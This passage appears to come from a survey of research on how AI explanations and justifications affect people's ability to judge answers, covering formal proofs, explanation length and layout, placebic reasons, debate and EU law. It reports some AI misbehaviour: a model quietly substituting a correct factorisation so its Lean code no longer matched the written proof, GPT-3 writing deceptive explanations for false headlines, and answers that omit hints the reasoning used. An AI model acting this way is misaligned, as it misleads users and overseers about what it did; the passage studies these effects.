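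### Certainty without understanding

Studying the argument is a separate task because the checks don't show why the hypothesis is true. If a computer assured a reader that the answer to the puzzle about the blocks is "yes", the reader would learn nothing about a taller tower. Knowing to look for the first block that isn't green would let the reader solve the puzzle for any height. Mathematicians want this kind of understanding from a proof because they hope to use its ideas on other problems.

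Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three new AI-assisted proofs by how "digested" they are. A proof about the Euler equations for fluids comes first because it has both a readable paper and a Lean version. A proof about the related Navier-Stokes equations comes second because its general strategy is clear, but its paper still needs to be written properly. The Riemann proof comes last, and Tao expects digesting it to take some time. Torres cites the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who predicted that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it.

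A proof that people can read may have the opposite problem. On the day Alpöge released the code, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that tried to prove the same result. Within about eight hours, several readers had found problems in it using AI models.

Mathematicians have begun to write guides to Alpöge's proof that begin with a brief account and then add detail, as the hardware staff did. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) opens with a three-part summary. Number theory gives an upper limit on certain sums over the primes. Analysis shows that this limit would be impossible if the function had a zero to the right of a certain line. A symmetry of the function then places all the relevant zeros on that line. The guide also explains that proving the upper limit is the hard part. A map of 14 components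 follows the summary, with links from each step to the Lean code.

Such links are useful only if the readable account and the code contain the same argument, and the two can easily differ. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof to translate into Lean. The proof was meant to show that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, but it wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. The model found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and used it to write a valid proof instead. Lean accepted the code, but the written proof was still wrong.

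Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in an earlier Navier-Stokes proof by OpenAI. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function (its rates of change), while the closest result in the Lean code requires five, so it is weaker. They don't claim that the paper's version is false, and the Lean code does prove the main theorem. But a mathematician who wants to use the paper's estimate elsewhere has to check the argument for it by hand, because the Lean code doesn't prove it.

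## How much detail to show

A designer who knows how to shorten a justification still has to decide how short to make it. Experiments offer some guidance, but they measure different things, including preference, speed, confidence and accuracy. These results need to be kept separate because the explanation people like best may not be the one that helps them catch a mistake, and a longer explanation can make readers more confident without improving their judgement.

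### Truthful explanations and extensive ones

Commercial recommendation programs often explain a choice in a single sentence. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, tested whether that much simplicity helps people understand a program. They built one that recommended songs:

1. It asked the listener to name five artists.
2. It searched the records of about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm, found the 15 with the most similar taste, and picked 20 other artists whom those people often played.
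3. It took popular songs by those artists and had 100 decision trees vote on whether the listener would like each one. (A decision tree is a series of tests, here on features such as tempo and loudness.)

The researchers varied two properties of the explanations. "Soundness" was how truthfully each part described the program, which is close to faithfulness. "Completeness" was how much of the program the explanation described. "Coverage" is a clearer name for this, because a complete explanation usually means one that states every premise and inference that one answer needs. An explanation of why the trees chose one song could be complete in that sense without covering how the program finds similar listeners.

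| Group | Explanation of the song | Coverage of the rest | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, high coverage | A sample of the trees that voted | 15 similar listeners, the program's certainty and an overview of how it works | Three of the top four scores |
| Medium on both | One tree that approximates the vote | 10 similar listeners and the certainty | Mostly among the lowest scores |
| Faithful, low coverage | A sample of the trees that voted | 5 similar listeners | Among the worst scores |
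| Unfaithful, high coverage | One feature, such as loudness | The same as the first group | Second-highest average |

Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs, with printed explanations in front of them. After each song, a researcher asked why they thought the program had chosen it. The score for understanding was the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones, rescaled to 0 to 10.

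In Kulesza and colleagues' study, the group with the fullest explanations understood the program best and trusted the explanations most. The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overwhelm people and the medium ones to work best. The two groups with high coverage also found the explanations more worth the effort of reading.

Detail about one part of the program was much less useful without the rest. The two groups that saw the sample of trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more information about twice as often as the others (7.0 times per person versus 3.3). They also kept returning to the sheets for earlier songs. One participant in the low-coverage group said they were still trying to grasp "this whole thing here".

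The one-feature explanations were easy to read, but some people could tell something was wrong with them. One participant couldn't understand why the program kept using loudness and never energy. The three lowest trust scores all came from this group. Kulesza and colleagues nevertheless suggest that if users find full explanations too much trouble, a designer should give up some soundness before giving up completeness. That may be reasonable for a playlist, but it is risky for a justification, because a user who is told only that loudness was the reason can't find a mistake in how the program used tempo.

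The study had only four or five people in each group, so it can't firmly establish any of these differences. It measured how well people understood the program but didn't test whether they could spot a bad recommendation. The results are most relevant to people who will use the same system many times and want to correct it.

Giving readers a full account doesn't guarantee that they will absorb it. Everyone in the study had a complete list of the features the program used, but at some point they all assumed that it used something else, such as the tone of the singer's voice.

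### What people say they prefer

People tend to prefer shorter proofs. *In the Head of the Beholder*, by Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, reports four studies. In the first, 16 students with a basic knowledge of logic read proofs about medical terms. One proof explained why a faulty terminology implied that amputating a finger is also amputating the whole hand. Each student saw four proofs, each in a different form: a long text, a short text, a long tree diagram and a short tree diagram. The short versions left out or merged easy steps. Students rated them as easier, and when they ranked the four forms, they put short trees first and long texts last.

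*On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022) found a similar but less uniform preference in a small study of people who often work with such logics. Ten of them compared a detailed proof with a shortened one. Six found the shortened proof easier, one chose the detailed proof, and three saw no difference.

Neither result shows that people understood the shorter proofs better. Alrabbaa and colleagues measured understanding in a later study of 173 people recruited online. The study used made-up statements, such as "Every woal is munted only with luxis that are kakes", so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. People ranked tree diagrams above text but scored no better with them. The study varied the shape of the proofs and whether readers could interact with them, but not their length. The tasks were also too hard, with an average score of 2.36 out of 12,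 so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

Whether people prefer a shorter explanation depends on what was cut from it. In *Explainable agency*, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) worked with a reasoning program that can infer, for example, that a ship is fishing illegally. They wrote three rules for simplifying its explanations, each removing one type of information, and asked 123 online participants and five industry experts to rate the results. People generally preferred the more complex explanations, but they wanted the lowest-level logical steps removed and disliked explanations that included what they considered common sense. The experts didn't need the explanations to include background knowledge, such as the location of ports.

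These ratings fit the advice to leave out only what the reader can supply. But Blom and colleagues measured satisfaction, so they can't tell us whether the preferred explanations would have helped anyone notice that the ship was fishing legally.

In automated fact checking, a program judges whether a claim is true and shows its grounds. The Berlin research institute BIFOLD describes a study by Vera Schmitt and colleagues in which people found the explanations useful, but they didn't consistently make people's judgements more accurate. More detail can also burden readers. Ferguson, Franklin and Lagnado, in *Explanations that backfire*, gave 573 people no explanation, an opaque one, a simple one or a detailed one for AI decisions about medical priority or the risk of reoffending. They warn that such explanations can cause information overload.

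### Longer explanations and confidence

Length by itself can make an answer seem more reliable. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was right. In the part of the study that varied length, 179 participants each saw 40 questions. Some were multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and others were trivia questions. The explanations came in three lengths:

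- **Long:** the model explained its answer with no limit on length. For GPT-3.5, the median was 115 words.
- **Short:** the model used as few words as possible, with a median of 34 for GPT-3.5.
- **No reasons:** the model gave its answer and said only how sure it was, in about nine words.

Long explanations made people more confident in an answer than short ones did, and short ones made them more confident than none. But the extra words didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this as the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons.

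Most participants lacked the knowledge to check the answers, and the researchers told those with trivia questions not to look them up. A reader who knows no physics can't check a paragraph about momentum. So the result is a warning about giving long explanations to people who can't check them, and it may not apply to experts. The models, which also included PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, are now old, but the problem comes from the reader's lack of knowledge, which a better model doesn't change.

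A few words about certainty were more useful than a long explanation. People rated answers that began "I am not sure" much lower than those that began "I am sure", even though the wording was unrelated to the model's confidence. The researchers then reanalysed only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's confidence, measured by the probability it had assigned to its answer. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones in those cases.

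How a system presents its certainty probably matters too. In the song study, three of the four groups had a sheet that showed the program's certainty, but only two people mentioned it. Readers are less likely to miss the certainty if the answer opens with it.

Cutting an explanation is also risky, because readers may not notice that a necessary step is missing. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read chains of reasoning in which researchers had planted different kinds of errors. Participants failed to spot the error and still reported high trust or agreement in 27.5% of trials when a step was missing, compared with 14.5% when the reasoning contradicted itself. Readers may have filled the gap themselves, as they do when a system says only that John got a C.

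### The same steps in a different layout

A long explanation can also be hard to check if it is badly arranged. In interviews reported in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people looking for errors in chains of thought complained that the text was too long, repetitive and badly organised. They lost track when the model went back and corrected itself. To find errors, some began with the plan, others went to the key assumptions, and one looked for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling.

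In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better layout helps. They gave 125 undergraduates worked solutions to school arithmetic problems. One problem was to find the area, in square feet, of a bathroom 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. Each student saw ten solutions, nine of which contained an inserted error, such as a wrong unit conversion. They had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

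| Layout | Judged correctly | Found the wrong step | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text with highlights, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Lines of simple program code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph with arrows between quantities | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

People were significantly more accurate with all three interactive layouts than with plain text, but the differences among the three were not statistically significant. Much of the graph's advantage may therefore come from features that all three shared. Each put the problem beside the solution, listed the important numbers, and gave each quantity the same colour wherever it appeared. A designer could add these features to ordinary text without drawing a graph.

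The first column of results is weaker evidence than it looks. Since nine out of ten solutions were wrong, a student who marked every one as incorrect would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average. With only one correct solution per student, the study also provides little evidence about whether a layout makes people reject good reasoning. The second column is more convincing because a student who assumed every solution was wrong still had to find the step with the error among four to seven.

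Zhou and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in speed when they compared the layouts in pairs. They also report the same test statistic for accuracy, finding the wrong step, and time. This is probably a copying error, so the overall result is uncertain for at least two of the three measures.

These percentages probably don't carry over to harder subjects. Undergraduates can check school arithmetic by redoing it, but an error in a legal or medical argument may depend on a fact that readers can't learn from the argument, however it is laid out.

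*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) used a different design and found that more structure can make checking worse. The researchers showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, including a plain chain of thought, one that stated a plan before carrying it out, and one that split the problem into smaller ones. The test problems covered arithmetic, logic and questions that required facts from several passages. To keep the comparison fair, they used only the 27 problems that the model had solved correctly in every format, and then inserted errors into some of the solutions.

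Participants preferred the formats with plans and smaller problems, but they were better at finding errors in the plain chain of thought. The formats they preferred led them to mark correct reasoning as wrong more often. They also reported high trust in those formats and were less willing to check them.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Zhou and colleagues, who kept the steps the same and changed how students saw them. Lim and colleagues compared different ways of reasoning, so a plan added more text for people to read and check. The safest conclusion is that making existing steps easier to follow helps, while extra structure may only look helpful. Lim and colleagues' comparison was also uneven, because for the factual questions they inserted errors into only two of the six formats.

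Interactive layouts may also help people understand long written proofs. *Explorable Proofs* (2026) describes a tool that links a proof's text to a formal version so that readers can explore its steps. Readers answered more questions about the proof correctly with the tool than without it. These questions tested comprehension, though, and a reader can understand an argument well without noticing that it is wrong.

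Even simple highlighting can mislead. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) summarises earlier research in which highlighted reasoning helped people recognise correct answers but could make wrong ones more persuasive. A highlight directs attention to the facts the system used, but the mistake may be in something the system overlooked.

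### What AI companies show

According to Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary of their models' reasoning, while DeepSeek R1 makes its full reasoning available.

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it said it didn't want to show users the raw reasoning directly. It wanted to monitor that reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, so it couldn't train the model to make the text acceptable to users. It also cited user experience and its own competitive advantage, since rivals could learn from the full text. When Anthropic introduced summaries with Claude 4 in May 2025, it emphasised length. It said that a smaller model condensed only the longest reasoning, about 5% of cases, and that users could see the rest in full.

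Only the concern about users' experience is a reason to think a summary is better for the reader. Outsiders can't compare the companies' summaries with the originals, so they can't easily find out what the summaries omit. In Young's hint experiments, the models' final answers were much less likely than their reasoning to mention a hint, and a summary could omit the same information.

Palod and colleagues compared the options directly, using DeepSeek R1 so that they had the full reasoning. Participants who had finished high school judged answers to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answer, another also saw a summary written by GPT-4o-mini, and a third saw the full reasoning.

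People judged 53.8% of the answers correctly when they saw only the answer, 56.2% with the summary and 60.4% with the full reasoning. The full reasoning mainly made them more willing to accept right answers. They accepted 76.0% of these with the full reasoning, compared with 64.6% with the summary. It was no better than the summary at helping them reject wrong ones. Each group had only 25 people, so the four-point gap in accuracy between the full reasoning and the summary could be due to chance. The companies' own summaries may be better or worse than those in the experiment.

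The best choice seemed to depend on what the reader already knew. Palod and colleagues found that the reasoning or its summary was most helpful to people familiar with the problem. Those who weren't confident they could solve it did better with an explanation that gave arguments both for and against the answer.

A sensible compromise would be to show a summary first and let users open the full reasoning behind each part. That would suit readers who can follow the reasoning, but it wouldn't address OpenAI's concern about showing the raw text.

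### What European law requires

European law sets a minimum for explanations of some automated decisions. In the leading case, C-203/22, a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as too weak. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 on what that phrase means.

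The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula doesn't meet this requirement because most people can't interpret it, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because it isn't concise.

The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed with different data. Suppose a credit program considers income, address and missed payments. It could show an applicant that she would have passed if she had not missed two payments last year. She can check this against her bank records and dispute it if it's wrong, but she couldn't do much with a list of 300 weights.

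A company can't refuse to explain merely by claiming that the information is a trade secret. The Court also ruled out national laws that generally deny access when it would reveal a trade secret. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much she may see. An expert body can therefore examine the details even if the applicant receives only a short account.

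That part of the GDPR covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also applies when a person makes the final decision on the basis of an AI system's output. It covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including many in hiring, education and credit, but not critical infrastructure. People affected by such a decision have the right to a clear and meaningful explanation, from the organisation that used the system, of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide this right.

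Under the Act's original text, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules on high-risk systems. Since Article 86 covers only those systems, anyone relying on it should check the current text.

### Choosing a level of detail

No experiment has compared every combination of stakes, expertise and ease of checking, so the suggestions below are starting points. The last column gives the evidence for each one.

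| Stakes | Reader | Ease of checking | Suggested detail | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Anyone | Easy, such as a fact in a document | The answer and the sentence that supports it | Some. Lamm and colleagues found a small gain in accuracy. |
| Low | Novice | Hard | A short answer that begins with how certain the system is | Some. Steyvers and colleagues found better judgement when the wording matched the model's confidence. |
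| Moderate | Able to redo the work | Moderate, such as a calculation with several steps | Every step, one at a time, beside the original problem | Yes, but only for school arithmetic, from Zhou and colleagues. |
| Moderate | Regular user who wants to correct the system | Moderate | A faithful account of each part, with an overview of the whole | Weak. Kulesza and colleagues had 17 participants. |
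| High | Expert | Moderate | The disputable premises and steps, with routine logic hidden but available | Preference only, from Blom and colleagues. |
| High | Novice | Hard | Arguments for and against the answer, and a check by an expert | Some for the arguments, from Palod and colleagues. None for the combination. |
| High | Person affected by an automated decision | Hard without access to the system | The main factors and what would have changed the result | None here. The suggestion follows the ruling in C-203/22. |

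## Testing whether a justification informs or merely persuades

A test of whether justifications help people judge answers has to include some wrong answers. In the simplest version, two groups see the same mixture of right and wrong answers, but only one group sees the justifications. The researcher counts how many right answers and how many wrong answers each group accepts. If the justifications merely persuade, the group that sees them accepts more of both.

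Suppose a system gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. A user decides correctly by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

| What users see | Right answers accepted (out of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (out of 20) | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No justification | 70 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Justification A | 78 | 17 | 95 | 81 |
| Justification B | 74 | 4 | 78 | 90 |

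A adds only one correct decision, because users accept eight more right answers but also seven more wrong ones. B adds ten, even though it lowers acceptance from 80 to 78. A designer who measured only acceptance would choose A, which raises it to 95, and might drop B.

You couldn't tell the two apart with a satisfaction survey either. Users don't know which answers are wrong, so those who saw A can't report that they accepted 17 wrong ones. They may even be more satisfied than those who saw B, who rejected 22 answers and probably had to work harder.

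Even the number of correct decisions overstates how much A helps. The system is right 80% of the time, so somebody who accepted every answer would also make 80 correct decisions out of 100. If half of the answers were wrong, and users accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers as before, people with no justification would make about 69 correct decisions out of 100 and people with A about 56. The total also counts both kinds of mistake equally. A prevents eight wrongful rejections and causes seven false acceptances, so it does more harm than good if a false acceptance is even 15% worse than a wrongful rejection.

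Psychologists use a measure called discriminability, or d′, to separate how well people tell right from wrong from how readily they say yes:

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who accepts right and wrong answers equally often scores 0. Users score 1.15 without a justification, 0.92 with A and 2.28 with B. A therefore makes users slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. They make one more correct decision with A because they accept more answers from a system that is usually right.

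Published studies report false acceptance in two ways that are easy to confuse. Some report the false-acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers that users accept. It is 50% with no justification, 85% with A and 20% with B. Others report the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is 12.5%, 17.9% and 5.1% respectively. This second figure depends on how often the system errs, so it isn't comparable between studies with different proportions of wrong answers. If half of the answers were wrong, it would rise to 47% for A even if users behaved the same way.

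### Studies that measured only acceptance

Early studies of expert systems mostly tested whether explanations made people accept advice. Ye and Johnson gave 20 auditors three kinds of explanation from a simulated auditing program: a trace of its steps, the reasons behind its rules, and its overall strategy. The reasons behind the rules changed the auditors' attitudes towards the system the most.

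This result suggests which kind of explanation influences professionals most, and it fits the complaints that MYCIN lacked support knowledge. But it doesn't show whether the auditors would have caught a wrong conclusion.

Later writers sometimes treated acceptance as a benefit in itself. Darlington, in *Using Explanation Facilities in Healthcare Expert Systems*, argues for better explanations partly because they make users more likely to follow a system's recommendations. Darlington also cites research in which experts were more likely than novices to use explanations to resolve disagreements with a system. An overall acceptance rate would not show that difference, and an expert who rejected bad advice after reading the explanation would lower that rate.

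### Reasons with nothing in them

People may respond to being given a reason without weighing its content. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had someone ask to go ahead of people who were about to use a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if they heard no reason, and 93% agreed if they heard the empty reason "because I have to make copies". A real reason, being in a rush, worked no better than the empty one. When the person had 20 pages to copy, 24% agreed with or without the empty reason. The finding is therefore strongest for small requests.

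Researchers have since tested empty, or "placebic", explanations in software. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes a study of a system that recommended healthy choices, in which an empty explanation raised users' trust as much as a real one. In another study, people agreed with an AI classifier much more often when it gave empty explanations than when it gave none. But in one experiment, empty explanations increased trust only if people thought they came from a human. Empty explanations also can't teach anything. People who received usable advice on chess puzzles did significantly better in later tests than people who received empty text.

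AI models that act as judges respond differently from people. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports tests of 14 models that judged answers to questions about images. Plausible explanations made the models reject fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones (by about 11 percentage points). On average, their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not clearly change. Empty explanations made them slightly more likely to reject an answer. A designer who used AI judges as a cheap substitute for people could therefore miss the effect of empty reasons.

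### Reasoning traces and arguments for both sides

The experiment by Palod and colleagues (May 2026) that compared DeepSeek R1's full reasoning with a summary had two more groups. One saw an argument that another model wrote afterwards in favour of the answer, and the other saw arguments for and against it. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

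| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

(The paper gives slightly different figures for right answers elsewhere, such as 76.0% for the full reasoning.)

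Palod and colleagues' own table doesn't support their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative" and increased false trust compared with showing the answer alone. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, but of right ones by nearly 14. On the measure the paper calls false trust, in the last column, every kind of explanation did better than none.

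The two-sided version had the lowest false-acceptance rate, which makes it the most promising of the five. The summary also improved both columns, but by smaller amounts. Each group had 25 people who each judged four wrong answers, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% is about seven judgements out of a hundred, which could easily be due to chance.

Ratings of helpfulness illustrate why satisfaction is a poor guide. In 83.0% of cases, participants said that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning, even though the argument came from a model that hadn't produced the answer. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted only 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. With two-sided arguments, by contrast, people judged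 answers more accurately when they found the explanation helpful.

Debate is a stronger form of the same remedy, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of up to 100 words. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single adviser argued for one answer, which could be wrong, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

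The debate group started out less accurate, so it had more room to improve, but it also finished about nine points ahead. The improvement may not extend far beyond the claim under debate. When Carro and colleagues tested people on a related claim instead, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. In earlier studies they review, debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but otherwise it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

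Showing both sides of an argument doesn't stop one side from winning on style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, wrote AI debates about detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's arguments to add jargon, length, logical fallacies or a framing that anchored readers to an early impression. Among 369 readers, the changes shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not it accused the right person. The experiment couldn't establish which of the four tricks worked. The researchers also kept only rewrites that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary differences in style may matter less. A designer who shows both sides should still give them similar length and equally plain wording.

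### Explanations written to deceive

A mistaken system gives bad reasons by accident, but someone can also ask a language model to argue as well as it can for a falsehood. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, did this with GPT-3, now a very old model. People rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's verdict, and could then change their rating. A wrong verdict without reasons raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.3. For true headlines, the wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.7 points, and the explanation lowered it by another 0.7.

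The experiment included a group that saw only verdicts, so the effect of the verdict can be separated from the effect of the reasons. Most of the harm came from the verdict alone, and the reasons added to it. For false headlines, deceptive explanations were less convincing when their reasons, even if true, wouldn't have supported the verdict, as in "John failed physics, because physics is a hard course". This is encouraging because readers can notice that kind of flaw without knowing the facts.

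*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested whether a one-sided AI adviser could mislead people about COVID-19 claims. The adviser argued for a randomly chosen answer, so it was wrong half the time. When it disagreed with what people already believed, their accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. Among those who had started with mainstream scientific views, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. Debates between a right and a wrong answer led to fewer of these harmful changes of mind.

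Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested which styles of deceptive explanation people trust most. Their 205 participants each saw 40 questions with an AI's answer and explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong, and a language model had written explanations for them in various styles. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what it was based on. In about 65% of cases they chose the explanation, and in those cases they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones (4.53 versus 4.59). Participants trusted deceptive explanations most when they looked expert-written, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone. They generally trusted flattery and emotional appeals less.

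The near-equal scores are a reason to be wary of explanations that nobody checks, but the study can't show that the explanations caused the misplaced trust, because it had no group that saw answers alone. People who couldn't answer the questions themselves might have trusted the answers just as much without explanations. The study also measured trust by asking people about it, so it gives no false-acceptance rate.

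### Flawed reasoning and a confident tone

A justification can also mislead unintentionally, because a step is missing or false. In *Critical or Compliant?* (November 2025), 800 people each saw one moral scenario with a picture, an AI's verdict and its reasoning, which was either sound or contained one planted flaw. Participants said whether they saw an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

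| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |

The first row gives the baseline for the others, with 15.5% of people reporting errors that weren't there. A missing step raised that rate by only about 24 points, while a contradiction raised it by more than 50. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in the unedited reasoning of the six AI models that the researchers examined.

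People who agreed with a verdict were less likely to report an error in the reasoning. They may have stopped checking once they saw a conclusion they liked, or they may have agreed because they hadn't noticed the error, and the correlation doesn't show which. Moral questions are also unusual because readers often already have a view and can't look up the right answer.

Confident wording, such as "it is evident that", lowered the odds of reporting an error by roughly 40% compared with neutral wording, but it didn't change agreement or trust. A trust questionnaire alone would not have detected this effect. But the estimate seems to combine responses to sound and flawed reasoning, so some of the drop may come from fewer false reports of errors in sound reasoning.

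An AI system can state its uncertainty to reduce false confidence. According to the review of earlier work in *Is That Clear?* (2026), users rely less on an answer when a language model expresses doubt in the first person. Designers also want users to accept right answers, and a system that sounded doubtful about everything would lead people to reject those too. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises an experiment in which marking uncertain words, or withholding the direct answer, reduced acceptance of wrong answers but didn't reliably help people accept the right ones. Both methods often took users more time.

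### Explanations that people skim

All of these experiments assume that people read the explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) found that they often didn't. Participants looked at data about university students in Portugal and predicted who would drop out, then saw the AI's suggestion and made a final choice. Some saw no explanation, and others saw which facts had influenced the suggestion, shown as highlights, a bar chart or text. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases.

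In the later part of the study, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation that told people to pick the wrong option. Among those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. In that case, the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice. Across the study, people spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Skimming is a sensible way to save time, but it means that an explanation offers little protection when the user and the system make the same mistake.

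In a study by Spillner and colleagues, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its suggestion 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. Text explanations were the most persuasive. Among people with no experience of AI, they led to a switch in 76.7% of cases when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so they hardly helped these people tell right suggestions from wrong ones. For people with experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%. The researchers had planned a different analysis and turned to these comparisons after seeing the data, so the results for the smaller subgroups need another test.

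Asking people to decide first may itself reduce their acceptance of wrong advice, since it gives them an opinion to compare with the AI's. Spillner and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and others in which this and similar methods reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations did, although people liked them less. But a first choice can be hard to give up. In Spillner's study, people who had spent longer on theirs were less likely to switch, and more than half of those who were wrong stayed wrong when the AI was right. Final accuracy was 72.3%, no better than if everyone had followed the AI. Deciding first seems most suitable when accepting a wrong answer would do much more harm than rejecting a right one.

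### Evidence within reach

People check an AI's evidence when checking is easy enough. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment, also included in Sun's thesis on varied explanations (submitted in July 2026), that placed two evidence documents behind buttons on the same screen as the AI's verdict. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim. In earlier research with links to outside pages, people clicked on sources only 10–28% of the time.

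Each person saw eight claims, each with the AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. They had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research. One group saw no further explanation, another saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, such as a conflict between the documents.

| What participants saw | Used correct predictions | Used wrong predictions | Opened all the evidence |
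|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The explanations had no statistically significant effect on how often people used the predictions, right or wrong, but they made people open less of the evidence. Participants rated the verdict with reasons as more useful than the bare verdict, even though the group given reasons used the most wrong predictions. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations needn't cause overreliance when evidence is at hand, and the results are consistent with that. The gap between how often people used right and wrong predictions was about 37 points with or without reasons for the verdict, so the explanations added little that people couldn't get from the documents.

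Warren and colleagues deliberately balanced the certainty figures so that high certainty was no more common for right predictions than for wrong ones. People still used 62.6% of predictions with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. Stated certainty influences people even when it is unrelated to accuracy, so a designer should first check that the system is right more often when it reports high certainty.

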